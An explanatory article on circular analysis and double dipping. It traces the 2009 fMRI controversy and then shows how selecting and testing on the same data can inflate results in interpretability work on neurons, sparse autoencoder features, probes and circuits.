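# Circular analysis and double dipping in interpretability research

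## What did the 2009 neuroscience paper show about selecting and testing on the same data?

Circular analysis is a statistical error in which researchers use the same measurements both to choose what to study and to measure it. Statisticians have long known the error under several names, but it became openly controversial in brain imaging in 2009. It is a risk in any field where people search thousands of noisy measurements for the few that look interesting, including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside artificial neural networks.

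Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) illustrated the problem with a deliberately silly example in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*. They correlated ten trading days of temperature readings from a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska, with each of 3,315 stocks and other securities on the New York Stock Exchange. They then averaged the correlations of only the stocks that passed a high threshold. The average was −0.87, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, so these stocks seemed to rise when Adak Island got colder. But with 3,315 stocks and only ten days, some were sure to correlate strongly with the temperature by luck, and averaging their correlations measured that same luck again. Testing the selected stocks on prices from the following ten days would have shown that the relationship was due to chance.

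Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) gave the general account of the error in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They defined a circular analysis as one whose assumptions distort its results. They focused mainly on double dipping, which means using the same data to select something and then to measure or test it, when the test is not independent of the selection.

### When the same data may serve twice

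Selecting and testing on the same data is sometimes valid. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stated that it distorts estimates and invalidates significance tests whenever the test statistic is not independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the effect does not exist. One can check this condition by imagining that the data contain only noise. If passing the selection would still make an item more likely to score well, or badly, on the test, then the test is invalid on those data.

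A researcher measures a brain region under two conditions, A and B, picks out the places that respond strongly overall (high A+B), and then tests whether those places respond differently to the two conditions (A−B). When the noise in the two estimates is independent, the covariance between A+B and A−B is the variance of the A estimate minus the variance of the B estimate. With equal amounts of data for each condition, the two variances cancel and the procedure is sound. With more data for A than for B, the B estimate is noisier, so selecting on the sum favours places where noise pushed B upwards, and A−B comes out negative even though no difference exists.

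Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed on simulated noise that selection can bias a test even when the two sets of weights, here (1, 1) and (1, −1), are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their corresponding entries sum to zero. Some neuroscientists had argued that orthogonality was enough to prevent this bias. For an ordinary least-squares analysis, the weights must satisfy cₛᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹cₜ = 0, where cₛ holds the selection weights, cₜ holds the test weights, and X is the design matrix that records which condition was running when. Even this formula assumes that the noise at one moment is unrelated to the noise at the next, which is not true of brain scans. Researchers who want to reuse the data therefore have to show that their selection does not bias the test. The simple alternative is to test on independent data.

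### Selection as a kind of model fitting

Analyses commonly become circular by selecting some measurements and dropping the rest, weighting some more heavily than others, or sorting them into groups by how they responded. To demonstrate the problem with sorting, Kriegeskorte and colleagues gave 500 simulated channels random responses to seven conditions, assigned each channel to whichever of seven bell-shaped tuning curves it fitted best, and averaged within the groups. Every group seemed to have a strong, highly significant preference for its own condition. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) describes a less obvious case, in which an experimenter splits neurons into groups by their activity before a manipulation and finds that the quiet ones became more active afterwards. Neurons that measured low partly by chance will tend to measure higher the next time, even if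 the manipulation has no effect.

The three routes are closely related. A linear classifier, which sorts brain responses into categories, multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. Choosing a subset of measurements does the same, except that each weight must be one (included) or zero (excluded). The choice is therefore a fitted model, and like any fitted model it will overfit, meaning that its parameters will capture some of the noise along with the real effect.

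In 2009, Kriegeskorte and colleagues argued that researchers who would never evaluate a classifier on its training data still used the test data to choose its inputs. The problem with evaluating on training data was already well understood. Given 100 response patterns over 100 measurement sites, a linear classifier can virtually always separate them perfectly into any two groups, even if the patterns are random. Accuracy on the training data is therefore no evidence of a real difference between the groups, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no neuroscience paper that had relied on it.

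### Example 1: decoding a task from random numbers

The first demonstration used real scans from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records a signal related to blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Volunteers in the scanner looked at pictures of objects from different categories. In one task they judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues wanted to know whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, carried information about the category and about the task.

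Kriegeskorte and colleagues first used all the scanning runs to select voxels, keeping every voxel in the region that distinguished any pair of conditions at p < 0.001, without correcting for the number of tests. They then split the data, using odd-numbered runs for training and even-numbered runs for testing, and averaged the activity pattern for each condition in each half. They compared each test pattern with the training patterns of two conditions and assigned it to the condition with the higher correlation. Chance accuracy was 50%.

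Decoding accuracy exceeded 90% for both category and task. The researchers properly separated the training and test runs, but they had selected voxels using all the runs. When they replaced the scans with Gaussian random numbers and repeated the whole procedure, they obtained equivalent results. A voxel of pure noise is most likely to pass a threshold over all runs if its noise happens to be similar in the odd and even runs. Selection therefore favored voxels whose noise matched across the two halves, so the test set was not independent.

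When voxels were selected on data separate from the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, task decoding also fell to chance, while category decoding fell to about 75% but remained significant, in line with an earlier study. The circular analysis had exaggerated a real category effect and produced a spurious task effect that looked equally convincing.

### Example 2: a real region and a false difference

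The second demonstration shows that the problem is not limited to lax thresholds like the one in that example. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain volume of 30 by 30 by 20 voxels over 200 time points and placed an active block of 100 voxels at its centre. The block responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They added noise, smoothed the data, and searched the volume for voxels with a stronger response to A than to D.

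This search met the standards of rigour of the time. A cluster of voxels counted only if it was so large that noise alone would produce one that size anywhere in the volume in only 5% of cases. The researchers found this size limit by running the simulation 1,000 times with no effect in it. In the run they illustrated, the search found the true region but got its edges slightly wrong, because noise had lifted a few inactive voxels over the threshold and pushed a few active ones below it.

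They then averaged the activity in the selected region and tested A against B, where the true difference was zero. Over 100 repetitions, the test was significant at the 0.05 level 20 times, where a correct test would give about five, and at the 0.01 level nine times, where a correct test would give about one. The excess arises because the selection contrast A−D and the test contrast A−B share the noise in A. If the noise in the three estimates is independent and equally large, the two contrasts correlate at 0.5, so on average half of the noise that helped a voxel pass the selection threshold reappears as a spurious difference between A and B, in favor of A.

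Example 2 also shows how double dipping differs from the multiple-testing problem, which people often confuse it with. The more places a researcher tests, the more likely it is that at least one passes by chance. Multiple-testing corrections limit how often a search of pure noise finds anything, but they do not guarantee that the outline of a detected region or the measured size of its effect is accurate. The outline is a new and narrower hypothesis ("these particular voxels") that noise has partly shaped. Double dipping is using the same data to measure the effect inside that outline, which can give misleading results even when the region is truly active.

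Circular analysis and multiple testing overlap in one simple case. If a researcher tests many channels, picks one with p < 0.01 and repeats the same test on it with the same data, the second result must also be p < 0.01, and neither test accounts for the search. Many imaging studies of the period selected voxels at p < 0.001, uncorrected for multiple testing, and then analysed them again as if to confirm the finding. Kriegeskorte and colleagues wrote that the second analysis "effectively serves to help us forget about the multiple-testing problem".

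"Circular analysis in systems neuroscience" also distinguished double dipping from cherry-picking. A scientist who cherry-picks reports only the most favourable of many correct results. Double dipping distorts the results themselves, and most of the people who did it didn't realise they were doing so.

### How common the practice was

To find out how common the practice was, Kriegeskorte and colleagues read all 134 fMRI papers that *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2008. Of these, 57 (42%) contained at least one selective analysis that was not independent of the selection. Another 20 did not describe their methods in enough detail to tell.

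The figure counts papers with at least one such analysis, which may have been peripheral to the paper's claims, and the survey did not measure how large the distortions were. The researchers said they did not think all these studies were wrong in their main claims. Their subjective impression was that the most common practices were also the mildest, with plotting a region's average activity after choosing it for that activity being very widespread, and training and testing a classifier on the same data being rare. Distortion grows with the number of channels available and with the freedom to choose scattered ones, so a compact group of neighbouring voxels, as in Example 2, leaves less room for overfitting than the scattered voxels of Example 1.

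### The dispute over "puzzlingly high" correlations

Around the same time, Vul and colleagues noticed that studies of emotion and personality often reported correlations above 0.8 between a person's brain activity and their score on a questionnaire. These correlations seemed too high, because noise in either measure lowers the correlation a study can expect to observe. The expected correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities (how consistently each measure gives the same answer when repeated). With reliabilities of about 0.8 for questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI, even a perfect correlation should be observed as only about 0.74.

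Vul and colleagues asked the research teams behind 55 articles how they had computed their correlations. Of the 53 teams that answered, 28 had correlated every voxel with the questionnaire score, kept the voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation in those same voxels. In a simulation with ten subjects and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, this method produced very high correlations and clean-looking scatterplots.

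Selecting and testing on the same data can also produce more complex spurious findings. One study reported that activity in the insula correlated with jealousy over emotional infidelity in men (0.88) but not in women (−0.03), and that a second region showed the reverse pattern. The researchers had chosen the first location for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women. Vul and colleagues pointed out that random data could have produced the same contrast.

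Their paper first circulated under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", and the people it criticised objected strongly. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid procedure with a single inferential step. They argued that the scientific claim is that a correlation exists in a given place, which the search's significance test supports, and that the correlation value and the scatterplot only describe what the search found. Nichols and Poline, in their *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (2009), also thought the attack was overstated. They objected that it cast suspicion on sound methods of inference and that specialists already knew its valid points. In *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies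 of Emotion"* (2009), the statistician Lazar agreed that the correlations were inflated, and observed that this was ordinary selection bias, neither new nor unique to fMRI.

The defence of the significance tests was largely right, and Vul and colleagues accepted much of it. In their *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion"* (2009), they said that they did not object to a properly corrected search, that most of the studies had used suitable corrections, and that their pure-noise simulations might have misled readers. They also withdrew the suggestion that any single correlation was impossible, since a small sample can produce any value up to 1 by chance.

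The claim that nobody had relied on the size of the correlations is harder to defend. The reply quotes a 2005 paper, co-written by Lieberman, that compared a circular brain correlation with an ordinary questionnaire correlation. That paper concluded that the brain measure explained nearly five times as much of the variation between people (74% against 16%), which is a claim about size that the analysis could not support.

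The size of the inflation remained mostly unknown. Vul and colleagues knew of only one reanalysis, by Poldrack and Mumford, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56 when it was estimated from independent runs. The share of variation explained fell from roughly 66% to 31%, so a real effect remained at about half its reported strength, though one case can't represent the whole literature. Another commentator, Yarkoni, attributed more of the inflation to small samples, and Vul and colleagues found that the larger correlations in their collection tended to come from the smaller studies. They saw small samples as a second cause that adds to the effect of selection, because estimates from fewer subjects are noisier and selection inflates them more.

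A year later, several of the disputants wrote a paper together, *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010). Kriegeskorte, Vul, Nichols, Poldrack and the statistician Martin Lindquist each answered the same 14 questions in at most 100 words, then wrote joint answers that all five could accept. They agreed that circular analysis was a problem in neuroscience, that slight distortions were common and severe errors less so, that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, and that statistical inference from them is never acceptable. They jointly answered "No!" when asked whether the field should discourage exploration of data in favour of confirmatory tests.

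Kriegeskorte, Vul, Nichols and Poldrack still disagreed over whether a paper should print circular estimates. Kriegeskorte and Vul opposed it. Nichols would allow them if they were clearly labelled and a valid test had established the effect, and considered plots of the selected data essential for spotting outliers. Poldrack wanted any circular estimate to appear alongside a non-circular one. Nichols also thought that circularity caused very few false positives compared with ignoring multiple testing, whereas Vul held that nobody could know how bad most circular results were until someone reanalysed them. By 2010, no one on either side still defended a circular estimate as a measurement.

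### The parts of a neural network

In interpretability, researchers select from parts of an artificial neural network, a program that turns an input such as text or an image into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A neuron is a single unit in the network, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers take to stand for one concept, often a direction spread over many neurons. Researchers often find features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents the activations using a few features from a large dictionary. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that is trained to predict a property of the input from the activations, as the decoder in Example 1 predicted the picture category from voxels. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers claim carries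 out a particular behaviour.

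## How can picking out neurons and features mislead?

Neural networks might seem immune to double dipping. A brain scan contains noise from the scanner and the subject's body, but a computer can record a neuron's activation exactly, and the same prompt will produce the same number every time. Kriegeskorte and colleagues wrote that selection would distort nothing if only true effects determined it, and noise-free recordings seem to meet that condition.

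The objection holds only for claims about the recorded inputs. If a neuron was more active on ten sentences about cats than on ten about dogs, that is a fact about those twenty sentences. But researchers usually want to say that the neuron responds to cats, which is also a claim about sentences they haven't tested. Sentences about cats vary in length, wording and topic, so the average activation over any ten of them will differ by chance from the average over all of them. When researchers select neurons by such averages, this sampling error distorts the results just as scanner noise does.

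### The best of 10,000 neurons

Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons, each with the same mean activation for two concepts. Each neuron's activation has a variance of 1 across prompts and is independent of the other neurons' activations. A researcher runs ten prompts for each concept and computes the difference between each neuron's two mean activations. That difference has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of √(2/10), or about 0.45. The largest of 10,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the largest difference should be about 1.7.

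A real difference of this size would be a strong finding, because a prompt about the first concept would activate the neuron more than a prompt about the second roughly nine times in ten. With 50 prompts per concept, the best neuron should still show a difference of about 0.77, but in both cases the expected difference on new prompts is zero. Collecting more data before selecting helps only slowly, because the illusory difference shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 3,000 prompts per concept, whereas even ten fresh prompts give an unbiased estimate.

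Real neurons often respond alike, so there are fewer independent chances for a fluke, and the largest fluke is somewhat smaller. Some neurons also really do respond more to one kind of prompt than another. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which concerns choosing the best of several proposed changes to an AI system, gives a formula for scores that mix real differences with sampling error. On average, the best candidate's score overstates its true value by (1 − h²)σκ, where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is the expected maximum in standard deviations (3.85 for 10,000 neurons), and h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. If real differences between neurons vary as much as the sampling error does at ten prompts, h² is 0.5 and σ is about 0.63. The best neuron then shows a difference of about 2.4, only half of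 which is real.

### An audit of 17 language models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), Wu, Zhao and Chen checked four reported similarities between language models and brains. They used 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Their first rule was to select neurons on one part of the data and score them on another.

Wu and colleagues measured how selective single neurons were for particular concepts using d′, the difference between two mean activations divided by their standard deviation. In a model they called representative, d′ was about 6 on the data used to select the neurons and about 2 on held-out data. Several concepts fell below the null model, which used pseudo-concepts in place of real ones. A d′ of 2 is still a strong effect, so the neurons were not all flukes, but about two-thirds of the apparent selectivity came from the selection.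 Because d′ divides by the measured standard deviation, picking the highest value also favours neurons whose activations happened to vary little in the sample. The 10,000-neuron example leaves out this source of inflation. The paper reports these figures in a single sentence about one unnamed model, so the typical size of the drop remains uncertain.

The audit also showed that the rule for selecting neurons can determine the conclusion. Wu and colleagues gave each model the numbers from 1 to 40 and looked for neurons whose activation tracked the number. Ranking neurons by linear correlation returned only monotonic ones, whose activation rises or falls steadily as the number grows. A neuron that responds most to numbers around 20 has a linear correlation near zero, so this ranking could not place it near the top. When they used a criterion that also allowed for curves, they found bell-shaped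 neurons, which peak at an intermediate number, in every model. These were common among the 30 top-ranked neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, but rare or absent among the top 30 in the Qwen models.

Held-out data would not have exposed this error, because the monotonic neurons were monotonic on new numbers too. The error would have been to conclude that language models represent numbers only with monotonic neurons, when the ranking could not have selected any other kind. This is circular analysis, but unlike the 10,000-neuron example, it does not depend on chance.

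Wu and colleagues found a similar dependence when they searched for neurons specific to Chinese or English, switched them off, and measured the harm on held-out sentences. They first ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. Switching off the Chinese neurons did significantly more harm to Chinese than to English in all 17 models, but switching off the English neurons did significantly more harm to English in only five. When they ranked neurons by how strongly they fired, the asymmetry disappeared, and the effect was significant for each language in seven of the nine models tested.

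One of the four similarities held up in all 17 models. Probes could use a model's activations to predict the latitude and longitude of cities outside the probes' training data. They explained between about 43% and 68% of the variation, and almost none when the researchers shuffled the labels. Wu and colleagues pointed out that this analysis doesn't select single neurons, so it leaves less room for selection bias.

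### Labels tested on the examples that suggested them

Researchers often name a neuron or feature by reading the inputs that activate it most. If the top ten sentences all mention bridges, "bridges" is a sensible hypothesis. But presenting the same ten sentences as evidence for the label is circular, because the researchers chose the label to fit them.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model from Google, and showed how convincing a misleading label can be. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events with dates. In novels, they described characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

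To find out how general this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in BERT's activations, or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the random draws. They therefore found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons, even though there is no reason to think a random direction stands for a concept. Across four datasets, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

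Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT represents text. It gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to share a topic. Each dataset also covers its own small region of possible sentences, so the shared topic changes from one dataset to the next. Word counts support this explanation. In any single dataset, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose for between 23% and 30% of neuron–word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four datasets.

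Sampling error is therefore not the main cause of the BERT illusion. The song pattern would probably have held up on Quora questions that the researchers had set aside, and they discovered the illusion only by testing a different kind of text.

Automated labelling makes it easy to hold out examples, since a program can write labels from one set of inputs and score them on another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes such a test on SAE features from Pythia, a family of small open language models. The researchers split their text into three parts, for training the SAEs, labelling the features and testing the labels. They labelled each feature with the word that came next unusually often when the feature was active, and accepted the label if the word was more than four times as common as normal. As a check, they put 16 meaningless features, including random directions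 and scrambled features, through the same procedure, and all 16 failed.

They then took the 150 most strongly labelled features from each of four SAEs and tested, on unseen text, whether removing a feature made the model worse at predicting the labelled word in particular. Of the 405 features they compared with controls of similar activity, 45% passed, against 0.5% of the controls. The labels clearly carried information, but more than half of even the strongest ones failed. A label can still be right if its feature fails, because a feature can reliably accompany a word without the model using it to predict that word.

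### Localizers from brain imaging

Several recent studies have borrowed a neuroscience method called a localizer. Neuroscientists scan a person under two contrasting conditions, select the voxels that respond more to one condition, and study those voxels in a separate experiment to avoid double dipping.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, showed language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. They counted each number that a layer passes to the next as a neuron, and selected the 1% of neurons that most strongly distinguished the sentences from the made-up words. They then recorded these neurons' responses to new sentences and new made-up words, as well as to scrambled sentences and sentences with nonsense content words. The neurons again responded most to real sentences, so their selectivity was not a chance result of the first set.

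The same team also looked for neurons involved in theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think. They used only ten stories about false beliefs and ten control stories about things like outdated photographs. Neuroscientists find sets of this size sufficient for locating the relevant brain regions, but Llama-3-8B, for example, has 131,072 neurons to search. Even if none of them really distinguished the two kinds of story, the responses of the top 1% would still differ by roughly 1.2 standard deviations between the two sets, by the same arithmetic as in the 10,000-neuron example. In their main text, AlKhamissi and colleagues did not report checking these neurons' selectivity on new stories. They also switched the neurons off and tested the models on a separate set of theory-of-mind questions, which involves no double dipping. In four of the ten models, this hurt performance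 more than switching off random neurons.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) used the same 20 stories on 11 language models and got a worse result. Switching off the selected neurons did not reduce theory-of-mind accuracy significantly more than switching off random neurons or the least active ones. Neurons selected using arithmetic problems mattered more for theory of mind than those selected using the stories. With so few stories, the neurons may have been selected by chance, or they may respond to a real difference between the stories that has nothing to do with theory of mind. Testing them on new stories would help distinguish these explanations, because only neurons that respond to a real difference would stay selective.

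Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) ran such a check in *On Emergent Social World Models*, using 1,400 test items that they generated with GPT-5 from the materials of earlier brain studies. They selected neurons on 90% of the items and tested them on the other 10%, repeating this ten times with a different 10% held out each time. With their simpler selection method, the neurons still distinguished the two conditions significantly in at least eight of the ten rounds. With a stricter method, which scored each neuron by its weakest contrast between any two conditions, they did so in only five to seven rounds. Switching off the selected neurons reduced theory-of-mind accuracy slightly more than switching off the least selective ones.

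Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. They selected the top 1% of neurons separately on each half of the pairs. The two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their neurons, depending on the phenomenon, compared with about 1% expected by chance. As a null model, they relabelled half of the grammatical sentences as ungrammatical, and the overlap fell to 1.03%. Switching off neurons selected on one half lowered accuracy on the other half by an average of 7.6%, compared with 1.7% for random neurons. The drop ranged from 0.8% to 20.9% across the seven models.

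A study can split its data and still leave a gap in its evidence. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that support truthful answers. They cited the 2009 papers on double dipping and followed their advice by selecting neurons on one half of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark and running significance tests on the other half. They then switched the neurons off, and accuracy fell in all six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off just 37 neurons reduced accuracy from 62% to 43%, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference.

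However, Li and colleagues described this last test only as an evaluation on TruthfulQA, so it may have included the questions they had used for selection. They ran it ten times, changing the order of the answers but not the questions, and calculated significance from the variation between runs. That variation does not reflect the choice of questions, which is the relevant source of chance. Better evidence comes from two other benchmarks, TriviaQA and MMLU, where switching off the same neurons also hurt performance.

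### Why cherry-picking needs a different cure

Held-out data can correct double dipping but not cherry-picking. Suppose a researcher finds ten very clear features in a dictionary of 10,000, confirms each label on new text, and publishes only those ten. Every measurement is correct, but readers cannot tell whether the other 9,990 features are equally clear or mostly meaningless.

Choosing examples at random and stating how many there were to choose from solves this problem. If the researcher drew 100 features at random and found 30 with clear meanings, the share in the whole dictionary would probably lie between about 20% and 40%. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked their neurons at random, so their 80% figure is an estimate for BERT's final layer as a whole. The 45% in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also has a clear denominator, but it applies to the most strongly labelled features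 and is weak evidence about typical ones.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues pointed out that brain mapping can avoid both problems by analysing every location in the same way, reporting all the results, and correcting for the number of tests. The equivalent for a neural network would be to publish the scores of all its neurons or features and present any striking examples as illustrations.

### How common the error is

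Nobody appears to have surveyed interpretability papers for double dipping as Kriegeskorte and colleagues surveyed fMRI papers, so its prevalence is unknown. It can't be estimated from the studies described here, because most of them took precautions against it. Citations of the 2009 paper are also a poor guide. Li and colleagues cited it, but Wu and colleagues adopted the same rule about held-out selection without citing it. Two other papers that cite it, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) and *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026), compare language models with brain data and so belong partly to neuroscience.

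Kriegeskorte and colleagues observed that circularity tends to make results appear to fit the hypothesis better, which makes them more attractive to authors, reviewers and editors. This is some reason to expect the error wherever nobody checks for it.

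## How does the same error enter probes and circuits?

Linear probes can overfit in the same way as the linear classifiers used on brain scans. Suppose a researcher records a layer's 4,096-dimensional activations for 500 prompts and labels each prompt "true" or "false" by coin flip. Fitting all 500 labels means solving 500 equations, and the probe has 4,097 adjustable parameters (one weight per dimension, plus a constant). A solution always exists if no prompt's activations are an exact weighted sum of the others'. Real activations almost always meet this condition, so the probe can score 100% on its training prompts even though the labels are random.

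Collecting more prompts helps only slowly. A linear probe with half as many adjustable values as prompts, such as 4,097 values for 8,194 prompts, could still perfectly separate half of all possible labellings. Penalising large weights, as researchers often do, can prevent a perfect fit, but the training score is still too high.

Most researchers solve this problem by testing the probe on held-out prompts. But they can still bias the result if they use those prompts to choose the probe's inputs or decide which probe to report.

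### Choosing inputs before splitting the data

Some probes read only a few neurons or features. If a researcher picks them using all the prompts and then splits the prompts into training and test sets, the test set is not independent of that choice. The same mistake produced the false task decoding in Example 1 of the 2009 paper.

Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons that respond at random, and a researcher has 100 prompts, 50 with each label. The researcher keeps the 20 neurons that best distinguish the labels across all 100 prompts. The researcher then uses half of the prompts to train a classifier that assigns each prompt to the label with the nearer average, and tests it on the other half. Each selected neuron's average response differs between the labels by about 0.67 standard deviations, and the difference appears in both halves because both were used to select the neurons. The classifier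 should be right on about 90% of the test prompts, but it would be right only half the time on new prompts.

The remedy is to split the data first and select features using only the training prompts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), where they chose 16 or 128 features from SAE dictionaries of up to a million. In cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, researchers have to repeat the selection each time. Probing studies often have few samples and many dimensions. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), which describes software for scientific machine learning, notes that letting test data influence choices like feature selection causes the most bias under these conditions.

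### Choosing the best layer on the test set

Researchers often train a separate probe at every layer and at several token positions because they don't know in advance where the model holds the information. If they report the probe with the highest test accuracy, they have used the test set both to choose the probe and to evaluate it.

With 40 layers and five token positions, there are 200 probes. Suppose none of them can predict the label, and the test set has 100 prompts, half with each label. Each probe's accuracy has an expected value of 50% and a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest of 200 independent scores is on average about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the best probe should score about 64%. A single probe would reach that score by chance only about three times in a thousand, so the result would look convincing to anyone who didn't know about the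 other 199. With 1,000 test prompts, the best score would be about 54%.

In a real network, each layer adds its output to what it received from the layer below, so neighbouring layers have similar activations and their probes tend to misclassify the same prompts. If the 200 probes behaved like 20 independent ones, the best score on 100 prompts would be about 59%.

The few studies that measured this inflation found little of it. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter, at 12 layers in each of 16 models. Depending on the task, the best layer's score was 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points higher than the score they got by choosing the layer on separate data. They had 800 examples per task, so chance affected the scores less than it would have with 100.

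In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), Di Cicco used activations from the end of a coding prompt to predict whether the model's code would work. With 2,560 dimensions and only 444 tasks, a probe could have fitted any labels. Di Cicco warned that choosing the layer by test score would leak the test set into the selection, and instead chose it using only the training data in each of 50 random splits. On the held-out tasks, the probes had an average AUC of 0.881, where AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The eight layers' individual scores ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878, so picking the best one would have gained almost nothing.

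*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports negligible inflation in two models, but it compared careful selection with a fixed setting rather than with the best of several settings. That comparison could hardly have detected the problem.

The inflation can be larger when the candidates differ more. *EasyClassifier* (2026) tested software for comparing several types of classifier on ordinary datasets. In a check with random labels, the winning classifier scored 55.6%, while an estimate that kept selection and testing separate gave 48.8%.

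Choosing a layer on test data can mislead even when the better score isn't due to chance. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical facts written in textbook style and tested them on the same kind of material in other styles. The average drop in AUC was 0.095 when the best layer for each style was chosen using the test facts, and 0.160 when the layer was chosen using textbook material alone. Different layers may really suit different styles, but someone applying the probe to an unfamiliar style wouldn't know which layer to use.

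Settings other than the layer can matter even more. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) added artificial signals to a model's activations and compared how often a probe and the model's own answers located them. In the full sweep, the researchers chose settings on two random seeds and scored them on a third. But they stated that they picked the single setting for their main comparison after seeing the sweep. At that setting, the probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model 37.7%. This 45-point gap is much too large to be chance, but it describes one setting rather than the model's general ability, since the model reached 89.6% with a setting chosen to suit its answers.

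### A comparison that kept selection and testing apart

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes on SAE features add anything to five standard methods, using 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and reported its score on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. They pointed out that picking the best of many SAE probes by test score could have made SAEs appear to beat the standard methods when they did not.

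SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. When training data were scarce or one class was rare, SAE probes had the best validation score on up to 40 datasets, but including them still did not meaningfully improve test scores.

Kantamneni and colleagues did use test data in one preliminary step, narrowing down the many available SAEs by their average test scores across all the datasets. This would tend to favour SAE probes, so it doesn't weaken the negative result. They also ran the experiments at layer 20 because the standard methods did best there, which may have given those methods a small advantage.

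### How researchers find and score circuits

The most studied circuit task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". To find the components responsible, researchers run the model on this prompt and on an altered version, such as one with different names. They then run the original prompt again, replacing one component's activation with its value from the altered version. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" falls, the component matters on that prompt.

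Researchers repeat this over many prompts and average the effects. Many studies score the connections (edges) between components and keep the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. Testing every edge exactly is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, which show how the output would respond to small changes.

Researchers then measure faithfulness, which is how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour by itself. They leave the signals on the circuit's edges intact and replace those on all other edges. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) uses a common formula, (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)). Here m is the preference for the correct answer, C is the circuit, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does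 no better than ∅.

An intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that a component caused a change in the output. But it shows this only for the prompts tested, and the average effect over those prompts still contains sampling error. GPT-2 small, an early language model often used in circuit studies, has 32,491 edges under one common way of counting. Ranking them by average effect favours edges whose importance the sample happened to overstate, and scoring the circuit on the same prompts includes that error again. Many studies score the circuit on separate prompts, but these usually follow the same template as the prompts used to find it.

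A circuit can therefore mislead in three ways. Some of its edges may have been included by chance, it may work only on a narrow range of prompts, or it may depend on the method used to find it.

### Chance selection

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change with the sample of prompts. When they computed each edge's effect exactly in GPT-2 small, the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With a popular gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

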